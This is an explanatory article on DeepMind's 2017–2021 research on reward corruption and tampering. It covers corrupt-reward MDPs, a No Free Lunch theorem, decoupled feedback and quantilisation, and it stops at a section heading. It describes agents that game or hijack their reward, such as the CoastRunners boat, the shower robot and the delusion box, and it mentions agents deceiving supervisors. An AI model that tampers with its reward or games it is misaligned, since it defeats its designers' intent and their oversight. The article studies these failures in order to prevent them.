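# From corrupted reward to causal influence diagrams: DeepMind's research on agent incentives, 2017–2021

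## Reward in reinforcement learning, and the worry about it before 2017

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to maximise its total *reward* over time, where the reward is a numerical score. The designers choose how to score the agent instead of showing it the right action in each situation, and its behaviour shifts towards whatever scores well. The approach suits tasks where people can judge the result more easily than they can specify how to achieve it, but it works only as long as the score matches what they want.

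An agent may be able to raise its score without doing its task. Between 2017 and 2021 Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar, Ryan Carey, Shane Legg and others, most of them at the London AI company DeepMind, studied one form of this problem, in which an agent that maximises reward gains by corrupting its own reward signal. They first modelled false reward readings mathematically, then studied agents that alter the mechanism that produces their reward. They also developed the causal influence diagram, a graphical method for working out what an agent gains by observing or controlling some part of its surroundings. Their work builds on standard mathematics and on a worry that was already more than ten years old in 2017.

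### Markov decision processes

Theorists usually describe the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which has four parts:

- a set of *states*, the ways the world can be;
- a set of *actions* open to the agent;
- a *transition function* T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a *reward function* R, which assigns a number R(s) to each state s.

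At each time step, the agent observes the state, takes an action, moves to a new state, and receives a reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, which for an episode of m steps is E[R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(sₘ)].

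*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid as its running example. The agent walks around the grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose it gets one diamond into the goal area at step 5 of a 20-step episode and keeps the rocks out. It then collects 1 at every step from 5 to 20, for a total of 16. If it takes until step 15, it collects only 6. The steps it spends walking towards the diamond earn no immediate reward, but they are worthwhile because they increase the total over the episode.

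A learning agent does not know the transition function at first, and often does not know the reward function either. It tries actions, observes the states and rewards that follow, and updates its estimate of how much total reward each choice leads to. It then makes the choices with high estimates more often, while occasionally trying others in case they are better. Some agents also build a model of their environment and use it to plan. Because a learner's choices depend on its experience so far, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines its policy over the whole history of states, actions and rewards. The learning algorithm does not need a concept of a diamond. It receives a number as reward and treats any course of action that increases the total as an improvement.

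### Where the reward comes from

The mathematics of reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given, but in a working system somebody has to build it and some device has to compute it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that this holds even for something as abstract as the score in a board game. A sensor or a set of transistors produces the number, and a sufficiently capable agent could in principle interfere with it.

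The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues calls everything that produces the agent's reward the *reward process*. It typically includes a reward function, which is a computer program often running on a machine near the agent, and a mechanism that collects sensory data for the program. It may also include a way for the user to correct or retrain the reward function, since people often find it hard to write a good one from scratch and train one from human feedback instead. The program may contain bugs, the sensors may misread, and the agent may deceive or pressure the human supervisor.

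The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives, and the *true reward* is the number its designers would have wanted it to receive. Standard theory treats the two as equal or as differing only by random noise, which does little harm because it averages out over many tries. Everitt and colleagues were concerned in 2017 with systematic errors, where the observed reward is too high in particular states every time the agent visits them, so more data will not average the error away.

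The choice of what to count as the state also matters. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state may include only the positions of the dirt and the furniture, but the 2021 paper suggests using the state of the entire universe for an agent that acts in the wider world. That state includes the computer that calculates the reward, the cable that carries it and the person who supervises it, all of which the agent's actions can affect.

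### The boat and the shower

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example, which involved no faulty equipment. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The team had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so it had included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

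DeepMind (2020) later explained the same behaviour as a failure of *reward shaping*. Designers often give small rewards along the way, because an agent rewarded only at the finish may take very long to learn anything. These small rewards can change which policy is best, and here they did. The score counter worked as programmed, but its designers had chosen the wrong things to count.

In the second example, which is imaginary, the equipment does fail. A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, or triggers a software error, and gives it the maximum reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and cleaning earns an average of 0.4 per step, or 400 over a day of 1,000 steps. If the robot takes 20 steps to reach the shower and stands in it for the other 980, it collects at least 980. Any competent learner that has come across the shower will prefer it, and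 a better learner will find it sooner, so improving the learning algorithm makes the outcome worse. Amodei and colleagues added that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

Everitt and colleagues grouped both cases together in 2017 because in each the observed reward is high where the true reward is low. They added a case in which an intelligent agent deliberately takes over its reward channel. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after 1950s experiments in which rats kept pressing a lever that activated an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre and neglected to eat. Later work by the same group treats the boat case separately, because the boat exploits a badly chosen reward without tampering with the machinery that delivers it.

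### What "incentive" means

In this literature, an agent has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the total reward it can get. The term describes the agent's situation and implies nothing about what the agent feels, wants or understands. The boat in the lagoon had an incentive to circle because circling scored more than racing, and it didn't need to know what a race is. A related notion is the *instrumental goal*, something worth pursuing as a means to reward. Everitt and colleagues set two conditions for this in 2021. The agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must raise the agent's observed reward. They left open how much reasoning an agent needs to act on such a goal, and remarked that competence often comes before comprehension.

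*AIXIjs* (2017), a collection of demonstrations that run in a web browser, includes a simple example of the problem. An agent moves around a grid collecting rewards, but one tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle. No other reward on the grid is nearly as large, so going to that tile is the rational choice for a system built to maximise the number it receives, and calling it cheating adds nothing to the explanation.

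With this definition, a researcher can ask what an agent would gain from an action before anyone has built the agent, and without looking inside it. But knowing an agent's incentives is not enough to predict its behaviour. The house robot may never enter the bathroom during training, or may learn too poorly to connect the shower with the reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect such goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them, and they wrote in 2021 that most agents at the time were not capable of serious interference.

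### The state of the question in 2016

Much of the early theory built on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally rational agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but researchers can use it to state exactly what an agent of unlimited intelligence would do. Hutter had touched on the problem of a hijacked reward by 2005.

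Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It may replace its goal only if it can prove that the new goal is better by the standard of the old one. Later work on agents that change their own reward function returned to this condition.

Ring and Orseau introduced the *delusion box* in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. It is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own observations before receiving them. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward, and that from the agent's perspective "it is just doing its job". They also noted that Schmidhuber's design would not prevent this. The design protects the agent's goal but not the evidence the agent uses to judge its success.

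Hibbard proposed a solution in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011; journal version 2012). The agent would first infer a model of the world from its experience, then score the state of that modelled world instead of its raw observations. Blinding itself would then worsen its estimates and lower its expected score. Hibbard supported the idea with two small worked examples and acknowledged that he had no general proof.

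These papers concerned idealised agents, and practical readers could dismiss them as speculation about distant machines. In June 2016 Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to make the worry harder to dismiss by listing five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They thought it unnecessary, and often unhelpful, to invoke superintelligence. One of the five problems was *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes along with clean floors, it can pour the bleach down the drain. An advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer measure what people find useful.

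Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures share general causes, rather than being isolated mistakes for each designer to fix. Agents see only part of the world, so their rewards rest on partial measures. Complicated programs contain exploitable bugs. A measure that tracks the goal under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once something optimises the measure hard. Amodei and colleagues conceded that the problem might not arise in the simple systems of the time, or that engineers could correct it without much harm, as when testing reveals a broken feedback loop in an advertising system. But game-playing agents were already winning by exploiting glitches.

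*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested several preliminary remedies: caps on the reward, several different rewards at once, deliberate "trip wires" that reveal an agent's attempt to cheat, and a penalty for merely planning to replace the reward function. It also noted that work on the problem had been mostly theoretical and called for experiments, including environments in which a delusion box arises naturally. Later evidence has supported the practical side of the worry. The literature review in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes reward hacking as a practical problem recognised for ten years, and cites experiments in which language models interfered with their own reward under constructed conditions.

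In 2016, nobody had a single model that covered the boat, the shower and the rat and that could be used to prove which agents would fail and which might cope.

### The people

Researchers at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and at DeepMind built that model. Everitt was a doctoral student at ANU, where Hutter was a professor. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Tom Everitt, MSc* lists his earlier papers on avoiding wireheading and on agents that modify themselves. Krakovna, Orseau and Legg were at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. Orseau had helped devise the delusion box while at a research institute in Paris, so he directly connected the older theory to the new work.

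When the five published their joint paper on corrupted reward in August 2017, Everitt and Hutter listed only the Australian National University (ANU) as their affiliation. Their April 2018 draft, *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners*, lists Everitt at both DeepMind and ANU. His 2019 thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, carries ANU's name. By March 2021, Hutter also listed both affiliations.

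## 2017: a model of corrupted reward, and why agents cannot see through it

Everitt and colleagues started from the ordinary Markov decision process and added one function to it. They named the result the *corrupt reward MDP*, or CRMDP. It has finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, with every reward between 0 and 1. Alongside the transition function T and the true reward function R, it has a *reward corruption function* C, which takes a state s and the true reward there, and gives back the number that the agent receives:

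R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

R̂ is the observed reward function. The subscript on C means that the corruption can differ from state to state. If C_s leaves every reward unchanged, state s is non-corrupt and the observed reward there is correct. The agent sees its state and R̂(s), but it never sees R or C.

### Four kinds of error in one function

For the robot in the shower, C turns any true reward into 1 while the robot is in the shower and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged. In the boat race, the true reward might depend on the boat's finishing position or time, and C raises the observed reward along the loop in the lagoon. C can represent a bug in the scoring program the same way it represents a short circuit in a sensor, because it relates the true reward to the observed reward without specifying what caused the difference.

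The model can also represent wireheading, because a state can describe the agent's own machinery as well as its surroundings. C gives high readings in the states where the agent has hijacked its reward channel. The model even covers agents that receive no reward signal. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent infers a reward function by watching a person act. If it systematically misreads the person's action in one state as a wish to stay there, it will overrate that state, just as it would with a faulty sensor.

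Because the model is so general, it represents hijacking the reward channel as moving to a state where the observed reward was always wrong, and leaves out how it came to be wrong. The corruption function C never changes, and the agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues listed both restrictions among their open questions, and asked what would happen if the agent's own actions could alter C, as when it builds a delusion box around itself.

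### Measuring failure in true reward

Everitt and colleagues represent an agent's initial uncertainty about its environment with a *class* of CRMDPs, a set of possible combinations of T, R and C. The agent may know the class, but it must learn from experience which member it is in.

They measure performance by *regret*, the true reward that an agent misses compared with the best policy for its environment. Write G(μ, π) for the total true reward that policy π can expect over t steps in environment μ. Then

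regret of π in μ = (highest G(μ, π′) for any policy π′) − G(μ, π)

Unlike π, the comparison policy knows μ. The *worst-case regret* of π is its highest regret across all members of the class. If standing in the shower is truly worth nothing, the shower robot's regret for the day is about 400, the value of the cleaning it could have done, however high its reward readings were.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

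The paper's first theorem covers a class of environments that includes every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, with possible rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1. In this class, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. The theorem is named after the No Free Lunch theorems for optimisation from the 1990s. Its proof pairs each environment with another that has the same observed rewards but reversed true rewards, so that a true reward of r becomes 1 − r.

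1. Take any environment μ, with true reward R and corruption function C. Its mirror image μ⁻ has the same states, actions and transitions, but its true reward is 1 − R(s) and its corruption function is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). Both environments belong to the class, because the class contains every such function.
2. The observed reward is the same in both, since C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)). A policy therefore meets the same experiences with the same probabilities in μ and in μ⁻, and acts the same way.
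3. At every step, the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. Over t steps, then, G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t.
4. Let M be the highest total true reward that any policy can expect in μ, and m the lowest. By step 3, the highest total in μ⁻ is t − m. The regret of π is M − G(μ, π) in μ, and (t − m) − (t − G(μ, π)) = G(μ, π) − m in μ⁻.
5. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. But M − m is the regret of the worst policy in μ. Choosing the μ for which M − m is largest gives the theorem.

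In a simplified example, the robot can only shower or bake cakes, and it reads a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 at the oven. These readings may be correct, or they may be reversed, so that baking is worth 1 and showering 0. If the robot showers for 1,000 steps, it loses nothing in the first case and 1,000 in the second. If it divides its time equally, it loses 500 in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. Over a million steps, the smallest loss it can guarantee rises to 500,000, because extra experience only repeats the same readings.

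In their conclusions, Everitt and colleagues put the result more loosely, saying that without some assumption about the corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". This is true on average, since step 3 gives every policy an average total of t/2 if every environment counts equally with its mirror image. It is not true of worst-case regret, which is what the theorem is about. Suppose an agent has ten actions, one leading to state A and nine to state B. An agent that picks actions at random spends nine-tenths of its time in B, so it loses 0.9 per step if only A has true reward. An agent that alternates between A and B never loses more than 0.5 per step. Some agents therefore beat a random one in the worst case, although none can learn the true reward.

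Everitt and colleagues found the theorem unsurprising, because if rewards can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, observed reward has no connection with true reward and no agent could learn from it. They took the theorem as a reason to state exactly how the two are related. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) contains a similar No Free Lunch theorem for agents that infer what people want from what they do. Such an agent has to infer both a person's reward function and their way of planning, and behaviour alone does not determine a unique pair, just as observed reward alone does not determine both the true reward and the corruption.

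### Making the problem easier

Everitt and colleagues then assumed limits on the corruption. They divided the states into *safe* ones, where the designers have ensured that reward readings are correct, and *risky* ones, of which at most q are corrupt. The safe states might be those in which the agent is back in the laboratory that built it. The designers might also know that q is small relative to the number of risky states, without knowing which ones are corrupt.

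They also considered requiring that observed and true reward never differ by more than a small amount ε, but rejected this because all their motivating examples violate it, including the shower example, where the two differ by the full range of the reward scale.

They also made the environment easy to move around in and rich in reward:

- the agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap;
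- in every state it has an action that lets it stay there;
- for any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have true reward below δ, so that at least half of them, for example, are worth 0.5 or more.

The condition on rewards excludes worlds where the search is hopeless, such as one where every state is worth 0 except one, whose observed reward is also 0 because it is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues admitted that real environments rarely let an agent stay wherever it likes. Assuming that the agent can do so does not weaken a negative result. If an agent fails even when movement is easy and good states are plentiful, something else must be causing the failure.

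### Two Bayesian agents

To test these assumptions, they defined two idealised agents. Both are *Bayesian*, meaning they start with a probability for each environment in the class (the *prior*) and revise these probabilities as evidence arrives. Neither prior rules out any environment in the class. The *RL agent* chooses the policy with the highest expected observed reward. The *CR agent*, short for corrupt reward, chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward.

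Over a long run, both agents first explore and then exploit what they have found. They differ when a state has an observed reward of 1 that is probably corrupt. The RL agent goes there because it maximises only observed reward. The CR agent stays away if it has reason to think the true reward is low.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state, converges to the RL agent in simple settings. The CR agent represents a more hopeful line of work. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed an agent that infers a true utility function from its reward signal, and a rule that its actions should not change its beliefs about that function. Such an agent would have no reason to falsify its evidence, so one might expect it to cope with false readings too.

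Everitt and Hutter (2018) studied such ideal agents in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* because Bayesian theory is powerful and consistent, and because any intelligent agent gains by reasoning more like a Bayesian, so capable agents may converge towards the ideal. They also warned against reading too much into Bayesian results for practical agents, which update their estimates much less perfectly.

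### A hundred states and two false readings

Theorem 16 of the 2017 paper is about how badly these two agents can do. For any number of risky states, and any q of at least 2, there is a class of CRMDPs that satisfies all the assumptions above and in which both agents have a long-run regret per step of

1 − 1/(number of risky states)

With 100 risky states this comes to 0.99, on a scale where no agent can lose more than 1. (In the shorter conference version, Everitt and colleagues printed the total number of states in place of the risky ones; the proof in the full version supports the risky ones.)

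The construction has 100 risky states and 100 actions, where action k always leads to state k. The possible rewards are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. Suppose the agent visits every state and observes a reward of k/100 in state k.

The RL agent settles in state 100. In one possible environment, state 100 is truly worth 0.01, state 1 is truly worth 1.00, and the other 98 readings are correct, so good states are still plentiful. The agent earns 0.01 per step forever, while the optimal policy would stay in state 1 and earn 1.00 per step. After a million steps, the agent has earned about 990,000 less reward than the optimal policy would have.

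A more suspicious CR agent can lose just as much. For example, its prior might treat a perfect reading as a likely sign of a fault, so that it settles in state 90 after seeing all the readings. The class also contains an environment with exactly the same readings in which state 90 is worth 0.01 and state 1 is worth 1.00, so the loss is again 0.99 per step. The same argument works for any other state with a reading above the lowest. If the agent settled in state 1, which has the lowest reading, the loss would not require any corruption, because the agent would have chosen the worst state in an environment where every reading is correct.

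The proof assumes that, for at least one set of readings, the CR agent's prior leads it to expect a strictly higher true reward from one state than from any other. Almost every prior meets this condition, although some that are very symmetric across states do not. An agent that expected no single state to be best could divide its time among many states, and would then lose far less true reward under the construction.

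The safe states don't help here. The agent can return to the laboratory at any time, but the reward it observes there is the reward for being in the laboratory, which gives it no information about state 100.

### How much the worst case proves

Regret in the worst environment is a severe test, and it affects the two agents differently. It is fair to the RL agent, because an agent that looks for the highest reading is drawn to states where a fault has raised the reading. If chance alone decided which two of the 100 states were corrupt, regardless of their readings, the agent's favourite would be corrupt only one time in fifty. Everitt and colleagues made a similar point about their examples, where the agent prefers the corrupt states, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random.

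The case against the CR agent is weaker. By definition, no agent does better on average under the CR agent's own prior, so if that prior matched how often different faults really occur, no agent would be a better choice. Designers who know that faults usually produce readings of 1.00 can build that knowledge into the prior, and the agent will avoid such states. If they know exactly how observed and true reward are related, they can recover the true reward function, and Everitt and colleagues noted that their results no longer apply in that case. The theorem rules out a guarantee of good performance, so an agent that treats reward as evidence can still fail almost completely when its assumptions about faults are wrong, and nothing it observes will correct them.

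### Why the agent cannot check

That last failure occurs because in ordinary reinforcement learning the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, which Everitt and colleagues call *self-observation*. The agent therefore never gets evidence that contradicts an inflated reading. The construction with 100 states depends on this. If the agent could also learn about state 100 from state 50, where readings are correct, it could tell the environment where state 100 is worth 1.00 from the one where it is worth 0.01. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues proposed *decoupled feedback*, in which the agent can learn about states other than the one it is in.

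Self-observation also explains why other theory on corrupted rewards can be more optimistic. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) gives an algorithm whose regret over T episodes is, up to logarithmic factors, at most min{1/Δ, √T} + C. Δ is the reward gap between the best and second-best policies, and C, which denoted a function above, is now the total amount of corruption over all episodes. This is a good guarantee when corruption is occasional. But a robot that stays in the shower receives a false reward at every step, so C grows as fast as T and the bound allows the robot to lose almost all the reward it could have earned.

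Another approach, used in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), is to assume that each reading is wrong with a small probability ε, whatever state the agent is in. An agent that returns to a state many times will then mostly get correct readings. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves that some error is still unavoidable, using much the same device as the mirror images of 2017. It compares two environments, each with one state and one action, whose observed rewards have identical distributions although their true values differ. The difference is of order √ε, so it can shrink towards zero as faults become rarer. In the 2017 construction, the loss does not shrink as corrupt states become rarer. With two corrupt states among 10,000, the loss per step rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, because the agent goes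 to a corrupt state and stays there.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) keeps the CRMDP and its self-observing states, but assumes that designers can measure a distance between states and that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. Corrupt readings, by contrast, stick out from those around them. If neighbouring states such as 99 and 100 were 0.01 apart, this assumption would rule out the construction above, because the true reward could not drop from 0.99 to 0.01 between them. The agent can therefore check a reading against nearby ones, even though it observes each state's reward only from that state.

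Mancuso and colleagues' algorithm scores every state by how badly its reward reading conflicts with the others, then checks the states from worst to best. It marks a state as corrupt if its reading still conflicts with those of the unmarked states, and stops at the first state without a remaining conflict. They proved that this finds exactly the corrupt states, provided that each corrupt state conflicts more with the correct readings than any non-corrupt state conflicts with all the readings.

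They tested the method on two five-by-five grids. The true reward was 10 at the goal and fell to 6 in the far cells, but a few corrupt cells showed a reward of 11 when their true reward was 6. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, went to a corrupt corner and earned an average true reward of 48. With the corruption detector added, it earned 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, though it needed roughly twice as many episodes. The method worked even on a grid where the best route passed through corrupt cells, a case excluded by the assumptions of their optimality proof.

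These were toy environments, and the designers supplied the distance themselves. Choosing a suitable distance takes some knowledge of how the true reward varies, since one that is too small would rule out correct readings and one that is too large would let false ones through. Mancuso and colleagues named learning the distance from data as the priority for future work.

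## 2017: two remedies, cross-checked feedback and randomised choice

Everitt and colleagues modelled decoupled feedback on three existing ways of teaching an agent, all of which can tell it something about states other than the one it is in:

- In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), an agent and a person act in the same environment and both try to maximise a reward function that only the person knows. The agent infers the function from the person's actions, which indicate which of the reachable states the person prefers.
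- In *learning values from stories*, the agent takes in news reports, fairy tales and novels, and infers what people value from how they describe events and outcomes.
- In one version of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, a person occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation.

### Observing a reward from somewhere else

An ordinary CRMDP has one observed reward function. A CRMDP with decoupled feedback has one for every state, and R̂_s(s′) is the reward the agent observes for state s′ while in state s. At each step the environment picks s′ at random and shows the agent both s′ and R̂_s(s′). If the agent cannot observe the reward of s′ from s, it sees a blank, written #. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where every entry is blank except the one for the agent's own state.

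As before, some states are assumed safe and at most q of the others are corrupt, but a corrupt state is now one where the agent may receive false information about any state. In a non-corrupt state, all the information it receives is correct. This definition fits a sensor fault, since water in the robot's circuits garbles the information that arrives while the robot is in the shower, but not what arrives in the kitchen. Without these limits on corruption, the agent could not tell a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in the same way, and the No Free Lunch theorem would apply again.

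Everitt and colleagues illustrated the gain with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In the table, (0, 1) means a reward of 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2.

| | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

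With decoupled feedback, both states give the same answer. That answer could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the agent can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1). The ordinary agent has one reading for each state, and either could be false. It can rule out only (1, 0), which would require two corrupt states, so (0, 0) remains possible, where state 2 is worthless and only looks good.

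### How many observers are enough

Theorem 19 of the paper generalises this. The agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if, for every state s′, it can observe the reward of s′ from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states of any kind.

A safe state always gives the correct answer, so one is enough. Without one, the agent takes a majority vote. At most q observers are wrong and the correct ones all agree, so more than 2q observers guarantee a correct majority. In the hundred-state example q is 2, so five observers suffice. If the agent could observe state 100 from itself and four other states, at least three of the five readings would be 0.01, outvoting the reading of 1.00.

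To collect the readings, the agent in the proof wanders at random until it has observed every state from every place where that is possible. The expected time is at most

4 · D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

where |A| is the number of actions, |S| the number of states, and D the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. With ten states, four actions and D = 5, this comes to about 21 billion steps. A less wasteful explorer would need far fewer, but the theorem is meant only to show that the time is finite. Everitt and colleagues added that slightly weaker conditions would do if the agent worked out step by step which states were corrupt and then disregarded what it had observed there.

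Theorem 20 applies this to the CR agent, the Bayesian agent that treats reward as evidence and still lost up to 0.99 per step under Theorem 16. Under the conditions of Theorem 19, its regret per step falls to zero over time. The proof compares it with a policy that explores until it knows the true rewards, then runs UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm whose regret grows roughly with the square root of time. By definition, the CR agent does at least as well as this policy on average under its own prior. It therefore can't keep losing a fixed amount per step in any environment, because that loss, weighted by the environment's prior probability, would eventually exceed the comparison policy's average regret. The CR agent reasons the same way in both theorems, but in Theorem 16 it lacked the data to correct its beliefs.

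### Which kinds of feedback qualify

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only when there is no corruption, because the agent can observe each state only from that state itself. The other three methods differ in from how many states the agent can observe a given state.

An agent that learns from stories can hear them in many places, and they can describe almost any state. If it came across a corrupt state where every story was about its own greatness, the stories it heard elsewhere would outvote these. In semi-supervised learning, the agent can go back to the laboratory, a safe state, and ask a person there about the shower. Under CIRL, the agent sees only what the person does in the current state, which is informative mainly about states a few steps away. It may therefore get information about each state from too few places to outvote a corrupt one.

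Everitt and colleagues concluded that stories and human evaluation can overcome sensory corruption under reasonably realistic assumptions, and that CIRL probably cannot do so completely. That conclusion assumes that the errors depend on the agent's location. If the supervisor misjudges a situation, or someone has chosen the stories with a bias, the agent will get the same wrong answer everywhere and the vote will not correct it. A supervisor who judged the boat race by its score, for example, would repeat the designers' mistake from every state. The paper acknowledges such errors but leaves them to other assumptions. It recommends combining several sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

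### A supervisor misread

Researchers debated informally at conferences whether CIRL agents are vulnerable to this kind of corruption. Some held that such an agent has no reason to corrupt its evidence, because it uses what it sees only to learn about a true reward. Others held that it sees only an indirect sign of the true reward and is as exposed as any reinforcement learner. Theorem 19 could not settle this, because it gives conditions under which learning succeeds but does not prove that learning fails without them. Everitt and colleagues therefore constructed a case where learning fails.

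There are two states. The agent can go directly to either one, or it can choose an action called w, which lets the person's action influence where they end up. Whenever the agent chooses w in state 2, it sees the person choose the action that favours state 2. It has two hypotheses about why:

- **H1:** The person prefers state 1, and state 2 is corrupt. The person is really trying to get to state 1, which works half the time, and the agent misperceives the attempt.
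- **H2:** The person prefers state 2, and nothing is corrupt. The person is trying to stay there and fails half the time.

The agent sees the same action under both hypotheses, followed by a move to state 1 half the time, so repeated observation cannot distinguish them. It learns nothing about the person's preferences in state 1 because the person cannot influence what happens there. An agent that considers corruption less likely than correct perception will settle on H2 and stay in state 2 forever. If H1 is true, state 2 is the worse state and the agent suffers the maximum regret.

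The example shows that using behaviour as evidence does not by itself protect an agent, but it is somewhat contrived, because the person's control over the move has to be imperfect in exactly the way that makes the two explanations match. One false reading is enough to mislead an ordinary reinforcement learner. Everitt and colleagues took this difference as a sign that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable in practice.

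### Choosing at random among good states

Ordinary reinforcement learners are often much easier to build than agents that learn from people or stories, so some designers will have only a reward signal to work with. For them, the paper proposes *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, illustrates the problem with a program that is given the task of making money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash. Taylor's remedy was to have a program optimise less hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A person who takes an apple at random will very probably get a good one, but a person who searches as hard as possible for an extreme apple may end up choosing only among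 bad ones.

Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to CRMDPs. Their quantilising agent has a threshold δ between 0 and 1. It wanders until it has visited every state, lists the states whose observed reward is at least δ, picks one of them with equal probability, goes there and stays. Theorem 23 bounds its regret under the earlier assumptions that the agent can reach and stay in any state, that good states are plentiful, and that at most q states are corrupt. The argument has four steps:

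1. In the worst case, the corrupt states on the list are truly worth 0. The other states on the list are worth at least δ.
2. If the list has L states, the agent picks a non-corrupt one with probability at least 1 − q/L. Its expected true reward per step is then at least δ(1 − q/L).
3. Because good states are plentiful, L is at least (1 − δ)|S|. A higher threshold therefore gives better states but a shorter list, on which the corrupt states weigh more.
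4. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|). With this threshold, the regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

The theorem uses |S|, the number of all states, but its assumption about plentiful rewards covers only risky states, so the bound holds as written when every state counts as risky. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. The bound on regret rises to 0.53 when 10 percent of states are corrupt and to 0.75 when 25 percent are.

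In the hundred-state example, where two states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.86 and the bound is 0.26. Fifteen states have readings of 0.86 or more. If the true rewards are 0.01 for state 100 and 1.00 for state 1, a random pick from these fifteen earns 0.864 on average. The loss is 0.136 per step, compared with 0.99 for the RL agent.

These figures are averages over the agent's random choice. The agent chooses once and then stays, so an unlucky agent spends the rest of its time in a corrupt state, and nothing it observes afterwards will make it leave. With 0.1 percent of states corrupt, this can happen in up to about 3 percent of cases.

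Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that it may seem odd for randomness to improve a worst case. Randomising would not help if faults were scattered at random. They compared it to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but very slow on a few. Shuffling protects against someone who supplies one of the slow lists on purpose. In a CRMDP, the agent's own preference for high readings has the same effect as that opponent.

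They also speculated about their motivating examples. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so a quantiliser could give up about that much score and choose from a wide range of winning policies. Wireheading might yield far more observed reward than doing the intended task, and a quantiliser would then have to give up a lot of observed reward. But hijacking a sensor may take a long, deliberate sequence of actions, so few of the agent's available policies would do it.

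### Why ordinary randomness is not enough

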